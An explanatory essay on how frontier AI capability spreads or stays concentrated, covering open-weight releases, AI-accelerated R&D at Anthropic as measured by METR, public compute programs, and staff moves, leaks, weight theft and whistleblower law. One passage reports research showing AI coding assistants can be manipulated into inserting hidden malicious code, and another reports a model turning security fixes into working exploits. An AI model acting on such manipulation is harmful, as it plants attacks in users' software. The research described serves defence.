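Followers that build good models also have to release the weights to spread the capability, and so far many do. In July 2026, Thinking Machines announced Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion. Z.ai has also published GLM-5.3.

Companies change their minds about openness, however. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in 2024 that open models were better for privacy, that outside scrutiny made them safer, and that other developers would improve Meta's models. By April 2026, Epoch AI was citing reports that Meta's next generation would be closed, with open versions to follow "eventually". Accounts of what Meta did conflict, since the investor Tunguz (2026) lists Muse Spark, which Meta released that month, among the open models. Alibaba publishes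 most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success with R1.

Commercial incentives probably explain much of why followers publish their weights. A follower can't charge frontier prices for a weaker model, so it gives up little by publishing the weights, and it gains users and attention. Tunguz calculated in July that the median leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper to use than GPT-5.2, and that the cheapest was about 90% cheaper. The follower gives up more as it approaches the frontier. If the leading companies stopped selling their new models, a follower could soon have the best model on the market, and it would have more to gain from keeping the weights private. Withholding by the leaders could therefore reduce open releases by followers. A government that wanted its companies' models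 used around the world might encourage them to keep publishing weights.

Safety may give followers another reason to withhold their models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after a result like that.

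### Can the leader pull away?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", a remark quoted in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The basic arithmetic is easy. Let a pace of 1 mean one month of ordinary progress per month. Then:

gap after *T* months = starting gap + *T* × (leader's pace − follower's pace)

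Suppose that the leader starts six months ahead and internal use of its model makes it 1.5 times as fast for a year, while the follower continues as before. The gap becomes 6 + 12 × (1.5 − 1) = 12 months of ordinary progress. If the follower speeds up to 1.5 as well, the gap stays at six. The same gap looks different in calendar time:

| Follower's pace | Gap after a year, in months of ordinary progress | Months since the leader passed the follower's level | Months the follower needs to reach the leader's present level |
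|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 9 | 6 | 7.2 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The third column shows the kind of lag that Epoch publishes. If the follower's pace doesn't change, this lag rises only from six months to eight even though the gap in ability doubles, because the leader covered the distance faster than the follower will. If both sides speed up equally, the lag in calendar time falls.

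A constant pace is a simplification. If better models keep making research faster, the leader's pace rises during the year and the gap widens at an increasing rate.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index found that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, as reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic says in its own post that the share was under 1% in February 2026 and that its own models made the ratings. An index like this shows who does the work but doesn't measure how much faster the work goes.

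METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since tried to measure the speed directly by spending eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. On 5 November 2026 it reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR measured this with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, as Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports, but considered that share very uncertain. Much of the acceleration came from unreleased models.

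At 1.9 times the ordinary pace, a leader would add almost 11 months to its gap in a year if followers kept to the ordinary pace. Public scores show no such widening. The average lag of open-weight models behind released ones has grown by about a month at most, and the best released models have kept gaining about 14 ECI points a year. Followers may have sped up too, or the extra progress may be in models that outsiders can't test. METR may also have overestimated the speed-up. Its index relies on tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR's wider range, which allows for such problems, was 1.3 to 3 times. Because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, outsiders can't check much of this for themselves.

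It is a separate matter whether such a speed-up would feed on itself. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed amount of compute. They express the strength of each link in the process as an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The condition in their basic model is:

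*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones, *b* is the effect of AI capability on that discovery, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on capability. In traditional industries *a* is well below 1, because good ideas get harder to find. The feedback loop through AI, *b* × *c*, has to make up the difference. It weakens if experiments run short of computing power or the work still needs human judgement.

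Using existing data, they estimate that each additional ECI point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, and rising. At 14 points a year, research productivity would grow about sevenfold annually at 15% per point and a little over threefold at 9%. So the loop was probably not self-sustaining on the data available in September, though not by a comfortable margin.

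METR's later report makes the margin harder to judge. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. If those answers are accurate, the doubling would meet the 15% threshold as long as the new model were less than about five ECI points better than Mythos 5, but that difference is not public. The answers came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. A twelvefold gain is also hard to reconcile with models that improve only about twice as fast.

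In the simple model, the leader can pull away just by progressing faster than the follower, even if its progress never becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues from a different model that progress can be fast without self-amplification, which can also begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. Public scores are therefore an unreliable sign of self-amplification.

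Much therefore depends on the followers' pace, which METR's study of Anthropic did not cover. Followers use AI in their research, and some of it has come from the leaders. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study new model designs, and that SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. If the leaders withheld their new models, followers would have to do this work with the leaders' older models or their own. Their research would probably still speed up, but they would be using models months behind the leader's.

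## Public computing programs

If the leading developers stopped selling their best models, other developers would have to discover for themselves much of what they now learn from the leaders' outputs. That takes computing power, and private companies control most of it. Ramzan Ali's *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two-thirds of the cloud market. Public compute is meant to give universities, small firms and government agencies an alternative. On a publicly funded machine, researchers can train a model, study an open-weight one or test it for dangerous skills without a private lab's permission.

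### Three designs

Governments can provide computing power in several ways:

- A shared research cluster is a supercomputer that a government or university owns, at least in part. Researchers apply for time on it, usually for free.
- With subsidised commercial capacity, companies own the machines and the government pays part of the bill. India does this on a large scale.
- A public developer would employ its own researchers and train its own frontier model. Proposals for a "CERN for AI" are mostly of this kind. They take their name from the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where European governments share a machine that none of them would build alone.

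Nearly all the money so far has gone to clusters and subsidies, which help many small projects at once. Training a frontier model instead requires a single project to have a very large machine to itself for months. The comparison with CERN is also weak because a public AI developer would compete with companies for chips and staff, whereas no company was building a better particle collider.

### The main programs

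The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), run by the US National Science Foundation (NSF), mostly connects researchers with computers that other people own. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but GovExec (2026) reports that NSF is making it permanent. Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors take part, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. The pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NAIRR's new operations centre will receive $35 million over five years to provide a national portal, training and user support, not to buy chips. A Senate bill to establish NAIRR in law, summarised by Congress Docket, had not been enacted, so "permanent" may be too strong a word.

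The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, applies AI to science on a larger scale. In the mission's first year, the department chose 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals and secured $2.5 billion in computing and technology from partners, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The mission brought much less new public money. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood writes that the department relabelled existing research funds as Genesis money, in packages of $320 million and $293 million.

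The first Genesis machine, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* calculates that it has about 4,030 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in AI. The chipmaker AMD paid part of the cost and in return gets about half of the machine's time, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*.

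The department has bigger plans for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In October 2025 it announced Equinox, with 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* said Equinox would be delivered in the first half of 2026 but gave no date for Solstice. In late June 2026, Argonne's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still described both as "in the planning stages". In July, Argonne asked companies and universities for ideas on building and financing a centre with 100,000 GPUs, which matches Solstice in size, site and chip supplier. Argonne wants to build it mostly without taxpayers' money and estimates that the first phase needs at least $6 billion of private investment in 18 months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing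 center* (2026).

Private money could affect who gets to use the centre. Argonne invited organisations to co-fund or reserve capacity. CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 academic computing organisations, replied that access models built around the richest institutions would reach only a fraction of the researchers the centre is supposed to serve. It asked for an affordable tier for academics and students, and a way for smaller institutions to reserve capacity jointly.

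California's CalCompute has no machines yet. A September 2025 law created it and also set transparency duties for frontier developers. The law calls for a publicly owned cloud platform, preferably within the University of California, but that part of the law takes effect only when the legislature funds it. In May 2026, the advocacy group California Compute reported that the legislature had provided no money. A 14-member consortium must first propose a design, including costs and rules for use, by 1 January 2027. New York is further along, with a $400 million university consortium called Empire AI.

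Britain's AI Research Resource is free to researchers, small firms and start-ups, according to DSIT (2026), the department responsible. Its two clusters are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The government has committed over £1 billion to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030 and plans to direct more of its computing time to national priorities. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* gives the target as 420 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), which implies a starting capacity of about 21 exaflops. Start-ups in the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can receive up to 1 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

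The European Union had chosen 19 sites for "AI factories" by October 2025. These combine supercomputers with technical help, and start-ups and small firms can apply for free computing time. The larger "gigafactories" are meant to have around 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, compared the plan to CERN. The Commission raised the number to as many as five that April. But a gigafactory would mainly provide computing capacity for others, and would not necessarily produce a public model.

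In 2024, India approved about 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years for its IndiaAI Mission. By late 2025, private providers had offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average subsidised price of around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. The government has also given selected start-ups large blocks of GPU time to train Indian-language models.

### Publicly funded models

Switzerland has come closest to having a working public AI developer. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open-weight model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the training data and code as well as the weights, which most open-weight developers don't do. They trained it on the supercomputer Alps, which is tenth on the November 2026 TOP500 list (Tom's Hardware, *AMD grabs over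 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, 2026).

The larger Apertus model scored about the same as Meta's Llama 3.1-70B on the Apertus developers' own average of general language tests, but it was weaker in mathematics and coding. Apertus came out a month after OpenAI's GPT-5 and fourteen months after Llama 3.1-70B, which was not a frontier model even when it was released.

Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, also publishes its data and code. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and NVIDIA promised about $152 million in money and technology to an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. Ai2's Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model from November 2025, came close to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B in Ai2's own tests. Qwen3-32B was a mid-sized model, seven months older and well short of the frontier. These comparisons come from the developers and use different tests, so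 any lag inferred from them isn't comparable with Epoch's. But both models trail other open-weight models, which trail closed ones.

Scale explains part of this. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. Apertus has 70 billion parameters and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶, or eighty times as many.

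### A frontier training run on public machines

How long would a public machine need for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations? The answer depends on several assumptions:

- The project has the whole machine to itself, without interruption.
- Training uses 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the numbers in most scientific computing but much faster.
- The machine achieves 40% of its theoretical peak. The rest goes to waiting for data, communication between chips and failures. This is optimistic for a machine that its owners did not build for AI training.
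- The peak is 5 petaflops (5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) for each of the newer chips in Lux, Equinox, Solstice and Colossus 2, and 2 petaflops for the older ones in El Capitan and JUPITER.
- Where no measured power figure is available, each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking.

For Lux, whose peak is 20 exaflops, the calculation is:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (20 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about two years

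| Machine | GPUs or similar chips | Power | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux, Oak Ridge | 4,030 | 8 MW | 24 months |
| JUPITER, Germany | about 24,000 | about 17 MW | 10 months |
| El Capitan, California | about 44,500 | about 30 MW | 5 to 6 months |
| Equinox, planned | 10,000 | 20 MW | 9 to 10 months |
| Solstice, planned | 100,000 | 200 MW | 29 days |
| Colossus 2, xAI | about 473,000, inferred from power | 946 MW | 6 days |

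El Capitan is probably the largest publicly owned machine for this purpose. China's LineShine ranks above it on the TOP500, but that list ranks machines by high-precision arithmetic and shows no GPUs for LineShine. Universities could not use El Capitan for the run, because it is used mainly for nuclear-weapons research. The run would take four years on Lux, using the Genesis half of the machine's time. A British start-up can win a million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about 1/175 of what the run would need.

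The power figure for Colossus 2, from Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking of data centres, is more than thirty times El Capitan's. Training times differ by about the same factor. xAI would not normally devote the whole site to one run, but it could do several such runs in the time El Capitan needed for one.

Spending is even more lopsided. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital expenditure of about $725 billion for 2026, or almost $2 billion a day, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate, they would spend the cost of El Capitan, around $600 million, in about seven hours. The $6 billion that Argonne hopes to raise would last them three days, and NAIRR's five-year operations award would last 25 minutes. These comparisons exaggerate the gap in AI training, because the companies' budgets also cover ordinary cloud services and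 other things. But if only a tenth of the money went to frontier models, it would still be about 120 times the cost of El Capitan.

Solstice is the exception in the table. If Argonne builds it and gives one project the whole machine, that project could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a month. By then the project would probably be copying a model at least two years old, and a developer also needs a lot of computing power for experiments before the final run. Solstice could still make a public developer a serious follower of the leading companies.

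### What smaller machines can do

Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. Each of Lux's roughly 504 nodes has eight GPUs with 288 gigabytes apiece, or 2.3 terabytes in total. Two nodes can therefore hold one copy of the model with room for working data, so Lux could run about 250 copies at once.

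Researchers already use public machines to study AI models. A team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR resources to show that attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their output looked normal. Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric, which also uses NAIRR, lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models. Such studies require a model's weights, so researchers can't do them through an ordinary commercial service.

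Defenders could also use public compute to find and repair software flaws. A public agency with its own machines could run GLM-5.3, the model that turned Firefox fixes into attacks, on widely used software before attackers do. The agency could find many flaws without the best model, though it might miss those that only a withheld model can find.

Training people may be the most dependable benefit of public computing programs. NAIRR had supported 6,000 students by its second anniversary. Regulators and independent testers need staff who have worked with large models. Without public machines, most of that experience would come from jobs at the companies they oversee.

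Public machines can also act as a fallback supplier. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* describes how British firms that had started building on a frontier model lost it overnight because of a decision in another country. It calls this the whole case for sovereign AI. The university has an interest because it runs Isambard-AI, but the example is fair. In such a case, a firm that can run an open-weight model on a domestic machine loses some quality but can keep working. Argonne already offers researchers more than 50 models on its own systems, some of them open-weight, according to DonanımHaber's *2.688 NVIDIA çipiyle güçlendirilen süper bilgisayar, bilimsel keşifleri hızlandıracak*.

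### Delay, dependence and control

These benefits often arrive late, and a private leader's advantage usually lasts only months. Argonne was still planning Equinox in the month it was due to be running. Britain's planned £750 million AI supercomputer is due in 2030, and CalCompute's law gives the consortium fifteen months just to write its proposal. Governments can shorten the wait by renting commercial capacity, but then they depend on the cloud companies.

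These programs depend heavily on private suppliers. NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners in NAIRR, and Oracle and NVIDIA are supposed to build Solstice. Energy Secretary Chris Wright says the government will not design or build the biggest new machines itself, GovCIO reports. According to Ramzan Ali, cloud companies have favoured firms they invest in over other start-ups when allocating resources. Subsidies alone would not prevent this, because a customer with a voucher still needs a company willing to sell to it. The British plan sets aside £400 million for specialised chips, which might in time widen the choice of suppliers.

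Researchers on public machines also rely on private models for their daily work. *SC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) describes how users began running Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, on public supercomputers before most centres were ready. If those companies kept their next models for internal use, public researchers would fall behind in working speed as well as in hardware.

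Governments have reasons to favour some users over others. The British roadmap directs computing time to "strategic national goals", and the Genesis order prioritises fields such as fusion, critical materials and semiconductors. A grant committee could reject research that embarrasses the government or a company partner. If a public developer built a frontier model, the government could also reserve it for its own agencies. Open publication rules and independent allocation panels would help, but a government could suspend either on national security grounds.

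### What public compute offers against a withheld model

Researchers cannot use a public computing cluster to run a withheld model without its weights, and companies contribute to NAIRR by choice. More public computing power also does not stop a developer from using its model internally.

Public computing could help another developer build a model comparable to the one being withheld. A private follower has more reason to keep its weights closed as it approaches the frontier, but a public developer with a legal duty to publish would not depend on selling access. That makes a public developer the most relevant of the three designs, though governments have funded it least. It would need a computing system like Solstice for its own use, plus staff and experiments, and would probably still trail the leading developers. The Swiss and Ai2 models show that publicly supported teams can publish everything,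 but not that they can keep up with those developers.

Public machines would be more immediately useful if a developer agreed, or was ordered by a court, to hand over a model for inspection. Testers could then run the model without relying on the developer's computers, where the developer could watch every test. The computing centre would need much tighter security than an ordinary university cluster, which has thousands of users, and someone would need the power to obtain the model's weights.

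## Staff moves, leaks and whistleblowing

Even when nobody has the legal power to obtain a withheld model, information about it can get out through the people who work on it. They change jobs, make mistakes, talk to reporters and occasionally steal. Most of what gets out would not let anyone else run the model:

| What gets out | How it usually gets out | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
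| The fact that a capability exists | Staff talk, or someone publishes a document by mistake | Aim for the same result |
| Ideas, such as a training method | Researchers change employer | Train its own model, given enough computing power |
| Code and hardware designs | Mistakes and theft | Copy the software or build similar machines |
| Weights | Theft, or a leak by someone allowed to hold a copy | Run the model and train it further |

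### Noncompete agreements

A noncompete agreement is an employee's promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after leaving. Most American states enforce such promises, but a California statute, quoted by Vanderbilt Law School, voids any contract that restrains someone "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one and start at the other the following week.

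In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, Gilson (1999) argued that California's ban on noncompetes helped Silicon Valley overtake Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. Much of what engineers know is skill and experience that they can't fully write down, and it spreads when they change jobs. Californian engineers moved freely between companies and start-ups, while those in Massachusetts, which enforced noncompetes, tended to stay put. AnnaLee Saxenian had already described this contrast and attributed it to culture, but Gilson thought the law had helped to shape the culture. Companies would probably not have given up noncompetes voluntarily, because each would like to keep its own staff while hiring everyone else's. California's ban, which dates from the 1870s and had nothing to do with technology, prevented all of them from enforcing noncompetes.

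Two districts are a small sample, and they differed in many other ways. Gilson himself doubted that other regions could succeed just by copying the rule, because companies with less control over knowledge also have less reason to invest in it.

Economists have since tested the argument on a larger scale by comparing states that changed their noncompete laws with states that didn't. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, used every such change from 1991 to 2014. Where noncompetes became easier to enforce, high-value patents (those often cited by other patents) fell by as much as 19%, according to TechTarget's *Noncompete agreements hurt job mobility, innovation*. A later version of the study, *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, confirms Gilson's worry about investment, since companies spent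 more on research when they could keep their staff. But inventors moved less and started fewer businesses, and the net effect on innovation was negative. Reinmuth and Rockall (2023), in *Innovation through Inventor Mobility*, also find a negative effect, which is larger for the most novel patents. An article in ProMarket puts the fall in corporate patenting at about 14% within five years.

These studies all rely on changes in state law, so they are not fully independent. They support Gilson on the direction of the effect but provide little evidence of its speed. They also measure patents, which are public, but an AI developer that wants to hide a training method would not patent it.

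British courts will enforce a noncompete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. British employers also use garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll during the notice period but does no work and cannot start elsewhere. Business Insider reported in 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some departing staff to noncompetes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. A year is longer than the four to seven months by which AISI found open-weight models trailing on hacking in 2026, so some of what a researcher knew would be out of date by the time they started a new job. Employers rarely have to sue. A survey of 1,029 technology professionals by Matt Marx of MIT, described by the Richmond Fed, suggests that fear of a noncompete may be enough to make people comply.

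### How fast researchers carry methods to rivals

There is little direct evidence on how AI developers' secrets get out. In the 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American companies how quickly theirs did. Rivals typically learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and the details of how a new product worked leaked within about a year. Staff moves were one of several routes, along with suppliers, customers and professional meetings.

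Two cases in AI suggest a similar timescale. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and had trained the first version of Claude by the summer of 2022, about a year and a half later. Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in mid-2025 and released Muse Spark the following April. But Anthropic's founders had to build a company first, and Meta also spent heavily on computing power, so we can't tell from either case how much the researchers' existing knowledge contributed. A single method can spread faster than the ability to build a whole model, because a researcher could explain it in an afternoon, though the new employer would still have to train a model with it.

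Even in California, trade-secret law forbids departing employees from taking or using confidential information that is valuable because it is secret. Holding their new employer responsible is difficult. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, a month after suing one of its former engineers. It claimed that eight former employees had taken source code for its Grok chatbot and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Judge Rita Lin wrote that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" and dismissed the case in February 2026, but she let xAI try again.

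xAI amended its complaint, and on 15 June she dismissed it permanently, as Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* reports. xAI had still not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer, Xuechen Li, to take secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). The decision turned on OpenAI's role, not on whether the employees had taken anything. It suggests that a company can hire a rival's researchers fairly safely if it doesn't encourage them to bring documents or use any that they bring. Ideas in their heads are much harder to police than files.

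### Leaks and theft

The best-known leak of weights is that of Meta's LLaMA language model. Meta released it to approved researchers in February 2023, and within days the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, according to a letter to Meta from the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). Developers around the world could then run and modify it, and Meta could not recall the copies. By June, Meta was reportedly preparing a version for commercial use, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*.

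The LLaMA leak is a weak precedent for a withheld model, because Meta had deliberately sent the weights to outsiders. A leak today would also help fewer people, because larger models need more hardware. At two bytes per parameter, the largest LLaMA took up 130 gigabytes, which fits on two large GPUs. A model as big as Kimi K3 would need about sixteen of the GPUs in Lux. Rich companies and governments could use a leaked model at once, but a company that did so openly would risk prosecution. The weights would not include the methods or data for training the next model.

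Leaks in 2026 showed how easily a model's existence can become public. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One of them, a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, described the model as "far ahead" of all others in cyber capabilities and set out a plan to release it first to a small group. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that the model existed. It announced Mythos Preview in April, so the leak brought the news forward by only a few weeks. The leak also depended on the planned launch, because nobody would have drafted a blog post about Mythos if Anthropic had intended to keep it for internal use.

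Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, around 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). The code was for the "harness", the software around the model that tells it how to use other tools, and included no weights. People copied it widely, and Anthropic sent legal notices to have the copies removed. Within hours, one developer had used an AI tool to rebuild its core in another programming language, according to *Anthropic leaks source code for Claude Code again* (Shrivastava). The code also pointed to features Anthropic had not yet released. Competitors could learn from it how to build a better coding agent, but they still needed a model to use with it.

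Outsiders can also use a model without getting its weights. In April, a handful of people in a private online chat reportedly began using Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies, but a security executive estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. The developer can cut off this kind of access once it finds out. A model kept for internal use has fewer users, and none of them work at other companies unless the developer relies on contractors.

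The Linwei Ding case is the best-documented theft. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files to a personal account, and he continued for about a year. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) puts the total at more than 2,000 pages, covering Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. Meanwhile, one Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded another. A document he circulated for his own company said "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

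A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, he sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, still above the standard range of zero to six months (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). The United States then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The stolen designs could help someone build a machine for training frontier models, but Ding's company would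 still have needed the chips, the money and a model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security for model weights, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand the most capable states. It recommends that developers keep copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, and prepare for dishonest insiders as well as hackers. RAND judged that developers could not yet reach the highest level and would probably need government help to do so. Better security would make a withheld model less likely to spread through theft. Few advocates of diffusion would want to rely on theft anyway, because the thief chooses who gets the model.

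### Who may report what, and to whom

Employees can also disclose what a developer is doing with its model. In 2024, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that retaliation is also hard to prove. It cites an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch.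 OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she denies.

Lawmakers have begun to fill this gap. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that also created CalCompute, has protected some AI employees since January 2026. The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, Senator Chuck Grassley's May 2025 bill, would add US federal protection. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

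| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own duties | California's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power to act |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or public authorities; the public in limited cases |
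| Federal bill (pending) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to serious dangers | Federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor |

SB 53 protects only employees whose job includes managing safety risks. An engineer who runs the company's computers may know exactly who uses a withheld model but not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer only for reporting a suspected violation of law. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An executive who used a withheld model to gain political influence might never create such a risk. In Europe, an employee can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger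 is imminent. But the employee needs reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the AI Act, and it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

Keeping a model private is generally legal, so none of these laws would clearly protect an employee who told a reporter that the company was withholding a much better model. Mills's sources at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke anonymously, which was probably wise. The federal bill might even help developers keep their models private, because an employee could safely report weak security and the company would then have to fix it or ignore a documented warning.

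A whistleblower's report can stop misuse of a model without spreading the model. Suppose an employee tells the attorney general that an executive is using a withheld model to break into competitors' computers. Prosecutors would need records of what the executive did, but they would not need to give anyone the weights. Federal trade-secret law lets the employee disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Competitors would learn at most that the capability exists. If the employee published the weights instead, everyone would have access to the model, including people who intend worse misuse, and the executive could keep using it.

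### Would a secret last?

The record only partly supports the view that people in the AI industry change jobs too often for any secret to last more than a few months, which would make withholding mostly a problem that solves itself. The support is strongest for the existence of models. Fortune found out about Mythos before Anthropic announced it, and insiders told Mills about other unreleased models. Mansfield's companies and the two AI cases suggest that methods stay secret for closer to a year. The methods behind reasoning models spread faster, but public access to o1 helped. There is hardly any support for the view when it comes to weights. LLaMA's weights leaked from a group of outside researchers, and no public evidence shows that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, though a thief could have kept the theft secret.

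The opposing view is that companies will tighten security, divide staff into compartments and give more of the work to AI, until hardly anyone is left who could disclose anything. The number of people who know a secret matters a great deal. Suppose that each of *N* people has the same small chance *p* of disclosing it in any month, independently of the others. Then the chance that it is still secret after *t* months is:

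(1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

With *p* at 0.1%, an invented figure, the results are:

| People who know | Time until disclosure becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 weeks |
| 50 | 14 months |
| 5 | 11.5 years |

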